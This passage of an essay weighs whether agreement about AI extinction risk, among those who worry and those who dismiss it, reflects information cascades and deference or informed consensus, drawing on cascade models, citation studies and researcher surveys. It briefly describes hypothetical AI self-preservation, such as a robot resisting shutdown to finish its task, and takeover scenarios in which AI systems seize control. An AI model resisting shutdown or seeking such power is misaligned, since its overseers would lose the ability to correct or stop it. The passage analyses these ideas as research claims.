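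If a group's agreement is a cascade, a separate group may well settle on a different answer, whereas informed groups with the same evidence should agree. The binary model gives a rough idea of how much weight a match deserves. When each signal is right 70% of the time, a cascade ends up right about 75% of the time, so two separate cascades would reach the same answer about 63% of the time. Two well-informed groups would almost always match, so a match favours an informed consensus by less than two to one. Eight separate cascades would all agree only about 10% of the time, so eight matching groups would favour an informed consensus by about ten to one.

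Separate groups are hard to find. Researchers on different continents read the same papers and grew up with the same films about robots, and a widely shared bias could lead them all to the same mistake. Disagreement between groups would not necessarily indicate a cascade, because informed groups can differ in what they know or how they define the question. Musical taste also has no correct answer, and Salganik and colleagues describe their results as reminiscent of information cascades but not identical to them.

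### Do private answers match public ones?

Anonymous surveys are best at detecting agreement that comes from fear. If members conform to avoid sanctions, their anonymous answers will differ from their public statements, and they will overestimate how many of their colleagues sincerely agree (pluralistic ignorance). In an informed consensus, public and private answers match, and members guess each other's views fairly accurately.

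Asking people privately whether they believe what they say in public won't reveal a cascade, because people in a cascade do believe it. A questionnaire has to ask privately for both their considered view, which takes other people's opinions into account, and their independent impression, which doesn't. In a cascade, the considered views cluster while the independent impressions are more divided. In an informed consensus, the two sets of answers look much the same.

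Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the basic cascade experiment and added a version that rewarded participants for conforming to what others reported. In that version, a participant's guess could match the crowd's because of the other guesses, the reward or the participant's own evidence. We can't tell which without knowing what the participant privately believed.

Researchers in a small field may doubt that a survey is really anonymous and answer it as guardedly as they would in public. People also talk mostly to colleagues they get on with, whose views may be unusual for the field, so wrong guesses about what colleagues think aren't always a sign of fear. Independent impressions are hard to report accurately, since nobody can fully separate them from what they have absorbed from others.

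### Do views shift on small news, or when a leader shifts?

A cascade in the binary model can end after one or two unfavourable signals. Suppose instead that a hundred people, each with a signal that is right 70% of the time, had openly compared their signals and found 70 favourable and 30 unfavourable. The odds in favour would be about 500 trillion to one, and one more unfavourable signal would reduce them to about 200 trillion to one. No real group has a hundred independent signals about extinction, but the more separate evidence supports a view, the less any one item should change people's confidence in it.

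A leader's change of mind can also help distinguish a cascade from an informed consensus. In a cascade or a deferring group, followers should change their views when the leader does, even if the leader gives no reason, whereas members of an informed group should change theirs only as far as the leader's reasons justify.

In experiments, people in cascades are more stubborn than the theory predicts. *Fragility of information cascades* reports experiments that asked participants for their beliefs as well as their guesses. Cascades broke in only 15% of the situations where players had already seen five or more identical guesses. Players also double counted, becoming more confident with each further guess in the same direction, although in theory those guesses carried no information. A real cascade can therefore survive contrary evidence, and a group's failure to change its view is weak evidence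 that it is well informed.

A sudden collapse of agreement is stronger evidence of a cascade, but the cause matters. A leader may change position because of a new result, and informed followers may respond to the same result in the same week. If the result came out months earlier, though, and colleagues moved only when the leader did, they were probably following the leader. If they began to move before the leader's announcement, the evidence probably persuaded them.

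### Do citations lead back to a few unsupported sources?

Citations record how a claim spreads through published papers. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced the citations for the claim that muscle fibres in people with the disease inclusion body myositis produce beta amyloid and are injured by it. Beta amyloid is a protein known for injuring the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the relevant molecules in these patients, collected the 675 citations the papers gave for their statements about the claim, and noted which papers contained experimental data.

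He then identified the ten most authoritative papers with the kind of calculation that search engines use to rank web pages. All ten supported the claim, but only four contained data on it, and those four came from one laboratory. Six other papers contained data that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of those, independent laboratories had examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 and no more than five in each of the others, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to primary data, and the six critical ones received the rest. Rivalry between laboratories had little to do with this neglect, because the laboratory that produced the four supportive papers had also produced two of the critical ones.

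Review articles did most of the amplifying. Greenberg counted citation paths, which are chains that run from a paper to one it cites, then to one which that paper cites, and so on. Of about 220,000 such paths in the network, 95% passed through four reviews by a single research group. Some authors also altered what they cited:

- Three papers cited a study as confirmation, although it had found none of the protein in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Within ten years these three citations had become part of 7,848 supportive paths.
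- One subsidiary claim was that the protein builds up before other damage appears. Some authors stated this as a fact and cited papers that had only proposed it as a hypothesis. Nine of the 37 citations for it led to papers that didn't discuss the timing at all.

Other authors had ignored the critical data, which nobody had refuted. When Greenberg simulated a network in which every paper that supported the claim also acknowledged the contrary evidence then available, five of the six neglected papers became authorities as well.

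A cascade should produce this funnel shape, with many papers that lead back to a few sources and contrary findings that nobody cites. In an informed consensus, citations should lead to many independent sources, and authors should cite contrary findings and answer them. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar analysis that found the cascade pattern elsewhere in medicine, in 51 studies of an operation to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. The studies cited each other heavily, while a paper that questioned whether the operation works received only two citations.

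Greenberg says only that the amyloid belief is "possibly" an information cascade. Many authors may never have heard of the critical data, and if so, they had no contrary evidence to overrule. Repeating an accepted claim also makes it easier to publish and win grants, and he found biased or invented support in eight of the nine funded grant proposals he obtained. The citation network shows that the belief had a narrow base, but not why each author repeated it. Greenberg also didn't test whether the belief was true.

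Citations can also make a group look better read than it is. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* describes authors who learn about a study from an intermediate paper but cite only the original, which hides the copying. The opposite error is also possible, because citation bias can look like copying when there was none. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a researcher admits that she used to cite three twin studies in her talks on children's language disorders and for a year or two left out a fourth, which contradicted them. She had worked with its authors and knew the findings well, but she had formed a clear view and had trouble remembering results that didn't fit it.

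Much of the AI risk literature consists of arguments, so coders applying this test would have to decide which papers develop an argument of their own and which merely repeat one. Reasonable coders will sometimes disagree. Greenberg had a colleague check 17% of his papers, including all those with primary data, but a study of a contentious topic should probably have two people check every paper.

### One study for both groups

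A two-wave survey and a citation analysis could apply all six tests to believers and dismissers, using the same questions for both. At least one committed believer and one committed dismisser should run the study together, agree on the wording, and write down in advance which results would count as signs of a cascade. They could sample researchers who have published at the main machine learning conferences, as AI Impacts does, and add people who work on AI safety and people who have left that work. They would then classify respondents by their answers, regardless of employer. The questionnaire could run as follows.

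1. Before anything mentions extinction, respondents list their main worries about AI. They then estimate the chance of extinction or permanent loss of human control, or tick "I have never thought about this".
2. They give their independent impression as a separate number, and say whether they formed their view before or after joining their present field.
3. They write down the best reason for their view, the best objection to it and their reply. Graders from both camps score the answers without seeing names.
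4. They name up to five people or works that influenced them most, and estimate how far they would move if each person changed sides without explanation. The organisers send the same questions to everyone named, and continue until the chains end.
5. They guess the median estimate among people who share their view, and say whether they would publish their own estimate under their name.

The second wave would test how people respond to arguments and opinions that oppose their own position. The organisers would randomly assign respondents to four groups. The first would read a short opposing argument with no author named. The second would read the same argument under the name of a prominent researcher who endorses it. The third would learn only that this researcher holds the opposing view, and the fourth would read something unrelated. A month later, everyone would give an estimate again. The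 researcher's opinion alone should move people about as much as the argument does if they defer, but much less than a good argument that is new to them if they are well informed.

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the true popularity of songs in an online market of 12,207 participants to see whether a false impression of success would become self-fulfilling. The organisers could run a similar comparison without misleading researchers about their colleagues' beliefs, which would be hard to justify. They could tell a random half of respondents about the 3% of researchers who named existential risk as their main concern, and the other half about the 51% who gave extinction or something similarly bad at least a 10% chance. Each half would see the source and exact question, and the organisers could check whether the two halves' estimates move apart.

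The study is barely feasible. A sample as large as that of the 2024 AI Impacts survey would contain roughly 370 people who answer 1% or less. Splitting them into four groups leaves just over 90 in each, enough to detect a difference of about 20 percentage points in the share who change their estimate, but not a much smaller one. The organisers would also have to account for people who refuse to take part, as Dietterich did, because those who find the question silly may be the most likely to decline. They could telephone a random sample of the refusers and ask what chance they give to extinction and whose opinion on it they trust most.

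## Do people who worry about AI risk defer to a few founding thinkers?

Ben Garfinkel, who shares much of the worry about AI, has made a careful case that believers defer too much. In April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay that treated extinction by misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers never intended) as virtually certain, so that people could hope only to "die with dignity". Garfinkel saw the essay frighten people, and that June he responded with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He put the risk this century in the low to middle single digits of per cent, which he still considered extremely high. He complained that many people, especially newcomers, were taking a far higher figure from Yudkowsky, either directly or through what he called deference cascades, in which people defer to someone who has already deferred.

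He argued that Yudkowsky's record does not justify this much trust, and gave these examples:

- In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, and thought that it would wipe out humanity by default.
- In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he described a few programmers in a basement who have some deep insights and build, with little computing power, an AI that rewrites its own code and rapidly transforms the world. Progress since then has taken enormous amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's side better.
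- By the early 2010s he put the risk at around 50% and wrote as if the case were tight, although it relied on a sudden leap in AI's abilities that many researchers no longer find convincing.
- In the mid-2010s he leaned on theorems about coherent preferences. Later critics argued that these imply little or nothing about how AI systems will behave.

Garfinkel added that, as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these misses into account. But he also called his examples cherry-picked and said there was about a 50% chance he would have to correct something. He later conceded that he had not properly defended his main conclusion, that people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time, and said he might drop the example about coherence. Yudkowsky disowns everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier, which includes the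 two clearest failures. The 2008 debate is better evidence, since he was nearly thirty and had worked on the subject for years.

A poor record makes Yudkowsky a less reliable leader, but it doesn't show that anybody follows him. Garfinkel's evidence that people do was mainly the reaction to the April essay. It contained no substantial new arguments, yet it alarmed many readers, so they were probably reacting to Yudkowsky's opinion itself. This is a reasonable inference about one essay and its readers, but it is weak evidence of how believers in general came to their view.

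### Is a pioneer a good forecaster?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, wrote the fullest reply. He argued that a mixed record comes with breaking new ground, because most people without embarrassing predictions never made any bold ones. He thought deference mainly helps people choose which ideas to take seriously. For that purpose, he would trust Yudkowsky's general direction more than almost anyone else's, while allowing for some overconfidence.

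Garfinkel answered that having original ideas and attaching accurate probabilities to them are different skills. The first person to take an idea seriously may be a poor judge of it, since he has reason to be attached to it. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, argued that the exact probability matters a great deal for decisions about money. If the chance of doom from AI is 99.99%, work to prevent extinction by a pandemic is worth only a ten-thousandth of what it would be worth without the AI risk, because humanity would almost certainly die anyway. If the chance is 50%, that work is worth half as much as it would be without the risk.

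Ngo also pointed out that the effective altruism community, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, had moved strongly toward Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. He thought this was much better evidence of Yudkowsky's judgment than anything on Garfinkel's list. But the community's agreement supports Yudkowsky's judgment only if its members checked his arguments. If they moved because they trusted him, treating their agreement as support counts his opinion twice and makes the group look more reliable than it is.

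Ngo's stronger point is that people who report considered views tend to have better records than people who announce their independent impressions. If we choose whom to trust by record alone, we therefore end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring. Someone who bluntly states his own impression resembles the "revealers" who break wrong cascades in the model by Peres and colleagues. He is useful to the group even when he is wrong, as long as everyone else treats his opinion as one signal among many.

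### Filtered arguments and shared mistakes

People can also herd without trusting anyone's opinion. In January 2023, the forecaster Nuño Sempere wrote that very high estimates of AI risk made him uneasy, partly because of selection in which arguments people find and pass on. He argued that a small, able community had spent years looking for reasons to expect catastrophe, while no comparable community had worked as hard to find reasons to doubt it.

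Suppose there are ten equally good arguments, five on each side, and each one doubles the odds in favour of its side. Someone who knew all ten would be at even odds. If the people looking for danger have found all five of theirs, and hardly anyone has looked for the others, a newcomer might meet five arguments for alarm and one against. Weighing each correctly, she would arrive at odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94%. She has deferred to nobody, and she could explain her reasons and answer the one objection she knows. A test of whether believers understand their own case would therefore miss this problem. To detect it, we would have to ask how hard competent people have tried to refute the case.

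Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, argued in 2025 that deferring to Yudkowsky was very harmful, because people who rely on one strategist all make his mistakes at the same time. He nevertheless considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on extinction by AI. He recalls that between about 2016 and 2019 he told dozens of newcomers to stop trying so hard to defer. This is direct testimony that deference was common among people entering the field, though it relies on one person's memory.

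Benson-Tilsen thinks people can't stop deferring, since each of the main questions could take up a career, so he recommends that they say when they are doing it. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to the same forums, objected that several of Yudkowsky's strategic judgments had looked wrong to him at the time, and that he had said so in writing. He thinks people who planned to spend their careers on the problem could have studied these questions themselves. If he is right, outside criticism was available and too few people gave it weight, as we would expect in a cascade.

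### A central figure without a standard argument

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who are outside the community of believers, make a version of the deference charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded the AI company Mechanize and were responding to critics who say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the outcome. They complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument, but does have a central figure in Yudkowsky. They therefore respond to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, as the closest thing to a standard argument.

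Their main objection is that the book relies on parables and an analogy with evolution, and makes no prediction that evidence from existing AI systems could refute. If so, beliefs based on it would be unusually hard to change, because small pieces of contrary evidence wouldn't count against them. One reader replied that some dangers may not appear until systems are very capable, so people have to rely on logical argument in the meantime. Another thought the book's claim that AIs will have alien preferences was a distraction, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too. That reason for concern doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's argument.

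The lack of a standard argument can be evidence for or against a cascade. People in a cascade pass on a conclusion, and each may attach a different reason to it afterwards. But if several good arguments independently lead to the same conclusion, they provide the convergence of evidence that Miller's conditions for a knowledge-based consensus require. It would help to know whether believers kept their conclusion when they gave up the argument that first persuaded them.

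A survey from August 2020 has some data on this. Sam Clarke, who works on AI governance, and two colleagues wrote to 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause. One was the founders' original scenario, in which a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. The others were:

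- many AI systems that seek influence;
- systems that pursue easily measured goals in place of what people actually want;
- war;
- deliberate misuse.

The median answers for these five were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The researchers did not share a single story, and 69% said they had lowered their estimate for the founders' scenario since their first year in the field.

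People who defer to Yudkowsky and Bostrom would be unlikely to abandon the scenario those two made famous, so this result is evidence against simple deference. But it also fits the possibility that people kept the conclusion and replaced the reasons. The published results don't show whether their total estimate of the risk fell when they lost confidence in the original scenario, which we would need to know to decide between the two explanations. Some may also have lowered their estimate for that scenario only because they had come to think another kind of catastrophe would happen first.

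### Whom do believers say they follow?

Six tests could distinguish a cascade from an informed consensus, but direct measurements exist only for whom people defer to. The evidence on private answers, independent groups and people's grasp of the arguments is indirect, and the evidence on what happens when a leader changes his mind comes from individual cases. Nobody appears to have traced citations in the AI risk literature as Greenberg did for beta amyloid.

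The measurement comes from a second survey by Clarke. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that most people who gave a date for the arrival of very powerful AI (their "timeline") had never worked one out themselves. If so, people were treating each other's dates as independent assessments when all the knowledge came from "the same (e.g.) ten people".

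Copying leaves a group with fewer independent opinions, especially when many people copy the same person. Suppose a hundred people each state a date, and each has copied one of ten people who worked independently. If each of the ten was copied equally often, the average of the hundred dates is worth ten independent opinions. If fifty people copied the same person and the other fifty are spread evenly over the remaining nine, the average is worth fewer than four. This number is called the effective number of opinions. To calculate it here, take the share of the group that copied each person, square each share, add the squares, and divide one by the total.

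Clarke's post advertised a survey that let people name, in order, the three people they deferred to most on timelines. In October 2022, 91 users of two forums popular with believers answered. The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any other. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, and had written a report that forecast powerful AI by comparing the computing power used to train it with that of biological brains. Yudkowsky, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy came next. Giving more points to people's first choices hardly changed the order.

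Clarke and a colleague also grouped people whose views rested on similar assumptions. They put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's report in one cluster, and Yudkowsky and MIRI in another. The first cluster was much larger, since Cotra alone received at least about twice as many mentions as Yudkowsky. This is good evidence that a few people had a lot of influence on timelines, and fairly good evidence that Yudkowsky was not the most influential.

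The survey can't support much more than that. Its respondents volunteered, and they named people without saying how much weight they gave each one. One reader pointed out that "myself" was a flattering answer, because forum users admire people who work out their own views. The survey report also concedes that the line between deferring and having a view is vague, since nobody has settled how long you must examine an argument before your conclusion counts as your own. And someone might take a date from Cotra and the conviction that AI is dangerous from Yudkowsky, but a question about dates would record only Cotra. Nobody appears to have repeated the survey, or to have surveyed whom people defer to about the risk itself.

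It also recorded only the first link in each chain, although the people named may have been deferring too. A commenter on Clarke's post described, from memory, following one chain further. In 2018 more than a dozen people told him that AI was about to reach a certain milestone. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted had told them. He spoke to a couple of those trusted people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. AI reached the milestone about a year later. The chain ended with Hassabis, who had excellent private information and was not a founder of the AI risk movement, though an outsider might have mistaken the opinions for a dozen separate forecasts.

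Another commenter in the same discussion said that the argument about unfriendly AI made sense to him when he read Yudkowsky's essays in 2014 and 2015, but that he was mostly deferring because he had noticed how much smarter Yudkowsky was than he was.

### Do the habits against double counting work?

Believers have discussed deference cascades for years, and some have adopted habits meant to prevent them. Clarke proposed that people who give a timeline should also say how they arrived at it, for example by putting their own numbers into Cotra's model after half an hour's thought, or that they don't know whom to trust. In a thread linked to the 2021 survey *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, one forecaster put the risk at about 4% and called this an all-things-considered belief, "not just my independent impression". In a later discussion, another commenter said that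 he usually states a probability closer to the one he would hold without deferring, to avoid deference cascades.

In the binary model, Carol could solve the problem by reporting both her own estimate and her considered one. How well this works among real people depends on how many do it and whether they can tell the two estimates apart. Clarke wrote that he didn't often hear people explain how they had reached their timelines, and a reader reported that people often didn't answer when he asked. Another reader warned that a technical explanation can hide deference, because someone who hears "AI is N years away because of X" may remember X as the reason for their belief when they are really trusting the speaker. The same reader said that independent impressions and considered views tend to "bleed into each other over time".

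Still, few groups have terms for their own herding. Members who worry openly about double counting are less likely to be doing it unknowingly, but the group would have little need for such terms if its members rarely deferred to one another.

### How far do safety researchers disagree?

Estimates among people who work on AI risk vary too widely for them to have simply copied Yudkowsky's. For *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021), Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He asked how likely it was that the future would turn out drastically worse than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median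 answers among the 44 replies were 20% and 30%, and individual answers ran from about 2% to 98%.

On the question about AI systems that don't do what people intend, the five respondents who said they worked at MIRI gave a median of 70%, compared with 26% for those who named another organisation. The MIRI respondents may have deferred to its founder, Yudkowsky, or they may have chosen to work for him because they already agreed with him. At other organisations, researchers who knew his arguments well mostly did not share his degree of alarm.

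Such a wide spread of estimates rules out a cascade on the size of the risk, at least among these researchers, but there could still be one on whether the risk is worth devoting a career to. Bensinger wrote only to people who had already decided it was, and they may have taken that on trust before working out, or guessing, a number for themselves. This is consistent with Ngo's defence of deference, since he thinks Yudkowsky mainly influences which ideas people take seriously. Selection probably explains much of the agreement too.

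The estimates were not very firm. In their August 2020 survey, Clarke and his colleagues also asked for the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, and found a median of 10%, even though their question covered deliberate misuse and war as well as misaligned systems. Different people answered the two surveys, and only one of the 43 who named an employer in 2020 worked at MIRI. The wording differed too, and the 2020 questionnaire had fourteen answer options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal. Safety researchers therefore seem to share some of the sensitivity to wording that AI Impacts found among machine learning researchers. The median researcher in 2020 rated their confidence in their own estimates at only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

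These surveys also give some evidence on whether believers hide their views or misjudge each other's. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give a probability above 10% to a claim much like his first question. Only 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations (58%) did. The forecaster who put the risk at 4% erred the other way, expecting a mean of 14% when the actual means were about 30% and 40%. People inside the field didn't know what their colleagues thought, but they didn't all overestimate how alarmed the others were.

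Fear of looking alarmist may even have lowered some answers. One participant in the 2020 survey remembered feeling uneasy about writing 65% when he expected reputable colleagues to write 10%. If many people felt the same, anonymous estimates should be higher than public ones. A reader compared Bensinger's results with about fifteen earlier estimates and found them roughly the fourth highest. But the other anonymous surveys had produced lower figures, so anonymous estimates were not consistently higher.

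### Did anyone reach the same view earlier?

Several eminent scientists worried about AI risk before the recent founders did, which suggests that believers' agreement doesn't come entirely from those founders. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 warning from Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener wrote that as machines became more efficient and worked at a higher psychological level, the "catastrophe" of their dominance would come nearer. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, so the first one would be the last invention humanity need make, provided that it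 was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

These opinions are less independent than they seem. Good had worked for Turing as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park during the war, and Turing's lecture refers to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel in which a society destroys its machines for fear that they will supplant people. Tech Policy Press takes from Wiener the idea that existential risk is inherent in how we conceive of AI. If that is right, people who share this conception could independently arrive at the same fear and all be wrong.

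The early warnings show that the central idea, that people might lose control of machines more capable than themselves, does not depend on Yudkowsky or Bostrom. They are much weaker evidence of how likely that is, since none of these scientists gave a probability or had seen a modern AI system. The warnings also don't show how present-day believers came to agree, because someone who first met the idea in Yudkowsky's essays may have deferred to him even though Turing had raised it earlier.

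### What do studies of the field's networks measure?

Researchers have begun to study the AI safety field, but they have mostly measured who works with whom. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe how people enter it. In their opening example, a computer science student joins a student society, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online forums, chooses a career to reduce AI risk and goes to work at a technology company. They examined forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and concluded that together these sustain a single community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. The student reads *Superintelligence* early on, which is consistent with deference to a founding thinker. But the example is equally consistent with people choosing a community that already suits them, since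 the student was looking for a like-minded one from the start.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the same work to warn about intellectual monoculture and a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes that safety researchers publish their materials and disclose attempts to find faults in their own work, so that outsiders can check their claims. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a related criticism, that researchers who worry about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks. These are good conditions for a cascade, but they don't show that one happened, because members of a close-knit group that relies on reputation may still check each other's work.

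The largest quantitative study is Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about AI safety or AI ethics (the field concerned with present harms such as bias). They then mapped co-authorship, leaving out authors with only one paper. In this network, 83.1% of collaborations linked authors in the same field, and 5% of papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within a field rose to 90.7%.

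This is solid evidence that safety researchers work mostly with each other, though Roytburg and Miller classed just over half of the authors in their network as mixed because their papers used terms from both fields. Close collaboration would help an opinion spread through the safety camp, but it doesn't show that anyone adopted a colleague's view without examining it. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations because they consider citations a noisy record of intellectual influence, but a citation analysis like Greenberg's would be more useful for testing the charge of deference.

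The analysis would also have to trace links between forum posts, not just references in papers. Roytburg and Miller counted only conference publications, but Yudkowsky made much of his case in online essays, and both he and Bostrom wrote influential books.

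## Do researchers who dismiss AI risk defer to prominent skeptics?

Before deep learning took off in 2012, David Krueger knew the argument that AI systems might seek power and resist shutdown. It did not worry him much, because he assumed that researchers "must have good reasons" for their lack of concern. After ten years in the field, he wrote in a 2023 New Scientist column, *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?* (printed as *Facing AI extinction*), that he had come to think the main reasons for their lack of concern were cultural and historical.

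By 2012, he wrote, several waves of hype had come to nothing. Most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and worked on narrower tasks such as self-driving cars. When people outside the field raised the danger again, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant and dismiss their worries as science fiction. In his experience, the researchers often didn't know the arguments themselves.

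When he was younger, Krueger resembled Carol in the binary model, who has evidence of her own but gives more weight to what others appear to think. But the calm of a whole profession swayed him, and he names no eminent skeptic who did. His account is also one person's memory, and because he now wants the public to take the risk seriously, he may remember the calm as less thoughtful than it was.

People who accuse dismissers of herding may mean any of three things:

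- Dismissers follow famous skeptics such as Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team and has taught machine learning to millions of people online.
- They infer that AI is safe from their colleagues' lack of alarm, as Krueger did.
- They have never considered the question, so strictly speaking they aren't dismissers at all, although public debate tends to count them as such.

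Different evidence bears on each kind of dismissal. Someone who follows LeCun should change their view if he changes his. Someone who relies on colleagues' calm should change their view on learning that many of them worry, and someone who has never considered the question may change their answer after one good conversation.

### What reasons do skeptics give?

Field (2025) reports in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that LeCun thinks the probability of catastrophe is effectively zero. In his best-known argument, from the 2019 essay *Don't Fear the Terminator*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that people want to dominate each other because evolution gave them that drive, and that a machine can be intelligent without it. Stuart Russell replied online that a machine could resist people without that drive, because a robot that is supposed to fetch coffee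 can't do so when it is off and therefore has a reason to stop people from switching it off. LeCun answered that engineers would have to be very foolish to build a powerful machine without safeguards against this.

Believers call Russell's point instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would share some sub-goals, such as staying switched on. LeCun has heard the argument from one of its ablest defenders and has a reply. His reply may be too optimistic about engineers, but he is not deferring to anyone else's judgment.

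In 2015 Ng compared fear of killer robots to fear of overpopulation on Mars. In a later newsletter piece, *Existential Risk?*, he endorsed the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that each new technology sets off a predictable moral panic, such as the fear that elevators would cause brain fever. The argument has some force, since many warnings about technology have been wrong. But the examples come from a website that collects mistaken fears, so it leaves out warnings that proved right, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol.

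*AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, reports that the roboticist Rodney Brooks expects the dangers of AI to arrive gradually enough for people to change course. According to the same essay, many researchers who worry about AI are still building it as fast as they can. If so, seeing a danger coming may not be enough to make people stop.

In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a group of AI researchers grant that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is possible. They examine how it might happen, judge it unlikely, and conclude that public debate should focus on existing harms.

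In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell complains that some well-known researchers have resorted to arguments that "hardly merit refutation". Russell is an opponent of the skeptics, and even if their arguments are bad, they may not have borrowed them from each other. The prominent skeptics give different reasons, which is some evidence that they did not copy each other. But skeptics, like believers, can agree first and find their reasons afterwards.

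Less famous researchers give reasons too. Field invited comments on short texts about AI risk and published a selection. One respondent compared forecasts of rapid AI progress to the old claim that computers would match human intelligence once a chip had as many transistors as the brain has neurons. Another said that, by the same logic, Moore's law would eventually shrink transistors below the size physics allows. A third thought the pressing risk was "evil corporations", and a fourth thought current methods don't lead to general AI.

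Researchers who watched earlier forecasts fail have good reason to discount new ones. But they all watched the same failures, so their judgments aren't independent, and those failures are better evidence about when powerful AI will arrive than about whether it will be dangerous. Distrusting arguments without data is a sound habit in engineering, but, as Krueger argues, it works less well for a danger that nobody could safely test.

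The view that current methods won't produce general intelligence is a technical judgment that machine learning researchers are qualified to make. If it is right, the danger is at least further off. The argument from present harms is about priorities, and someone can accept it without thinking extinction unlikely.

### Do dismissers know the arguments they reject?

Field's survey is the most direct study of this question. Field emailed it to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Two-thirds of those who gave their occupation were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Respondents rated their familiarity with eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety, and then rated nine statements about AI from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

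Field found two clusters of belief, labeled "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People in the tool cluster tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off if they misbehave, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the agent cluster expected AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. People in the tool cluster knew fewer AI safety terms, and Field concludes that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it.

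Someone who thinks that AIs will be tools without goals ought to think that we can switch them off, so these beliefs would go together even if every respondent had worked them out alone. The clusters by themselves are therefore not evidence of copying. They also don't divide the respondents neatly into two camps. Of all respondents, 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

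The evidence about vocabulary is weaker than it looks. The abstract gives 21% as the share of respondents who had heard of "instrumental convergence", but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew the term well or fairly well. About 16% knew a little about it, and the other 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The results don't separate those last two groups, so we can't tell how many respondents had never heard of it.

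Researchers can also know an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 43% of respondents had never heard of "empirical risk minimization" or had only heard of it. The term is the textbook name for choosing a model that makes as few errors as possible on its training data, and many of them must do this whenever they train a model. 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation, which is most of what "instrumental convergence" means. At least one respondent in seven must have accepted that idea without being familiar with the name.

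Respondents who knew this term tended to agree slightly less that people overstate the risks (R = −0.23), but familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Even this correlation may come mostly from a few safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship during which Field ran the survey. Seven of them appear to have rated the statements, since the group's published averages are all whole numbers divided by seven. Their average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 among academics.

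If those seven knew the term well or fairly well, and knowing it made no difference to anyone else, a rough calculation still gives a correlation of between about −0.15 and −0.2 across the whole sample. Most of the published result could therefore come from seven people who were worried enough about AI to join a safety fellowship, where they would have learned the term if they didn't already know it. Concern about AI can lead people to read the literature, as well as result from reading it.

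### What did researchers say in long conversations?

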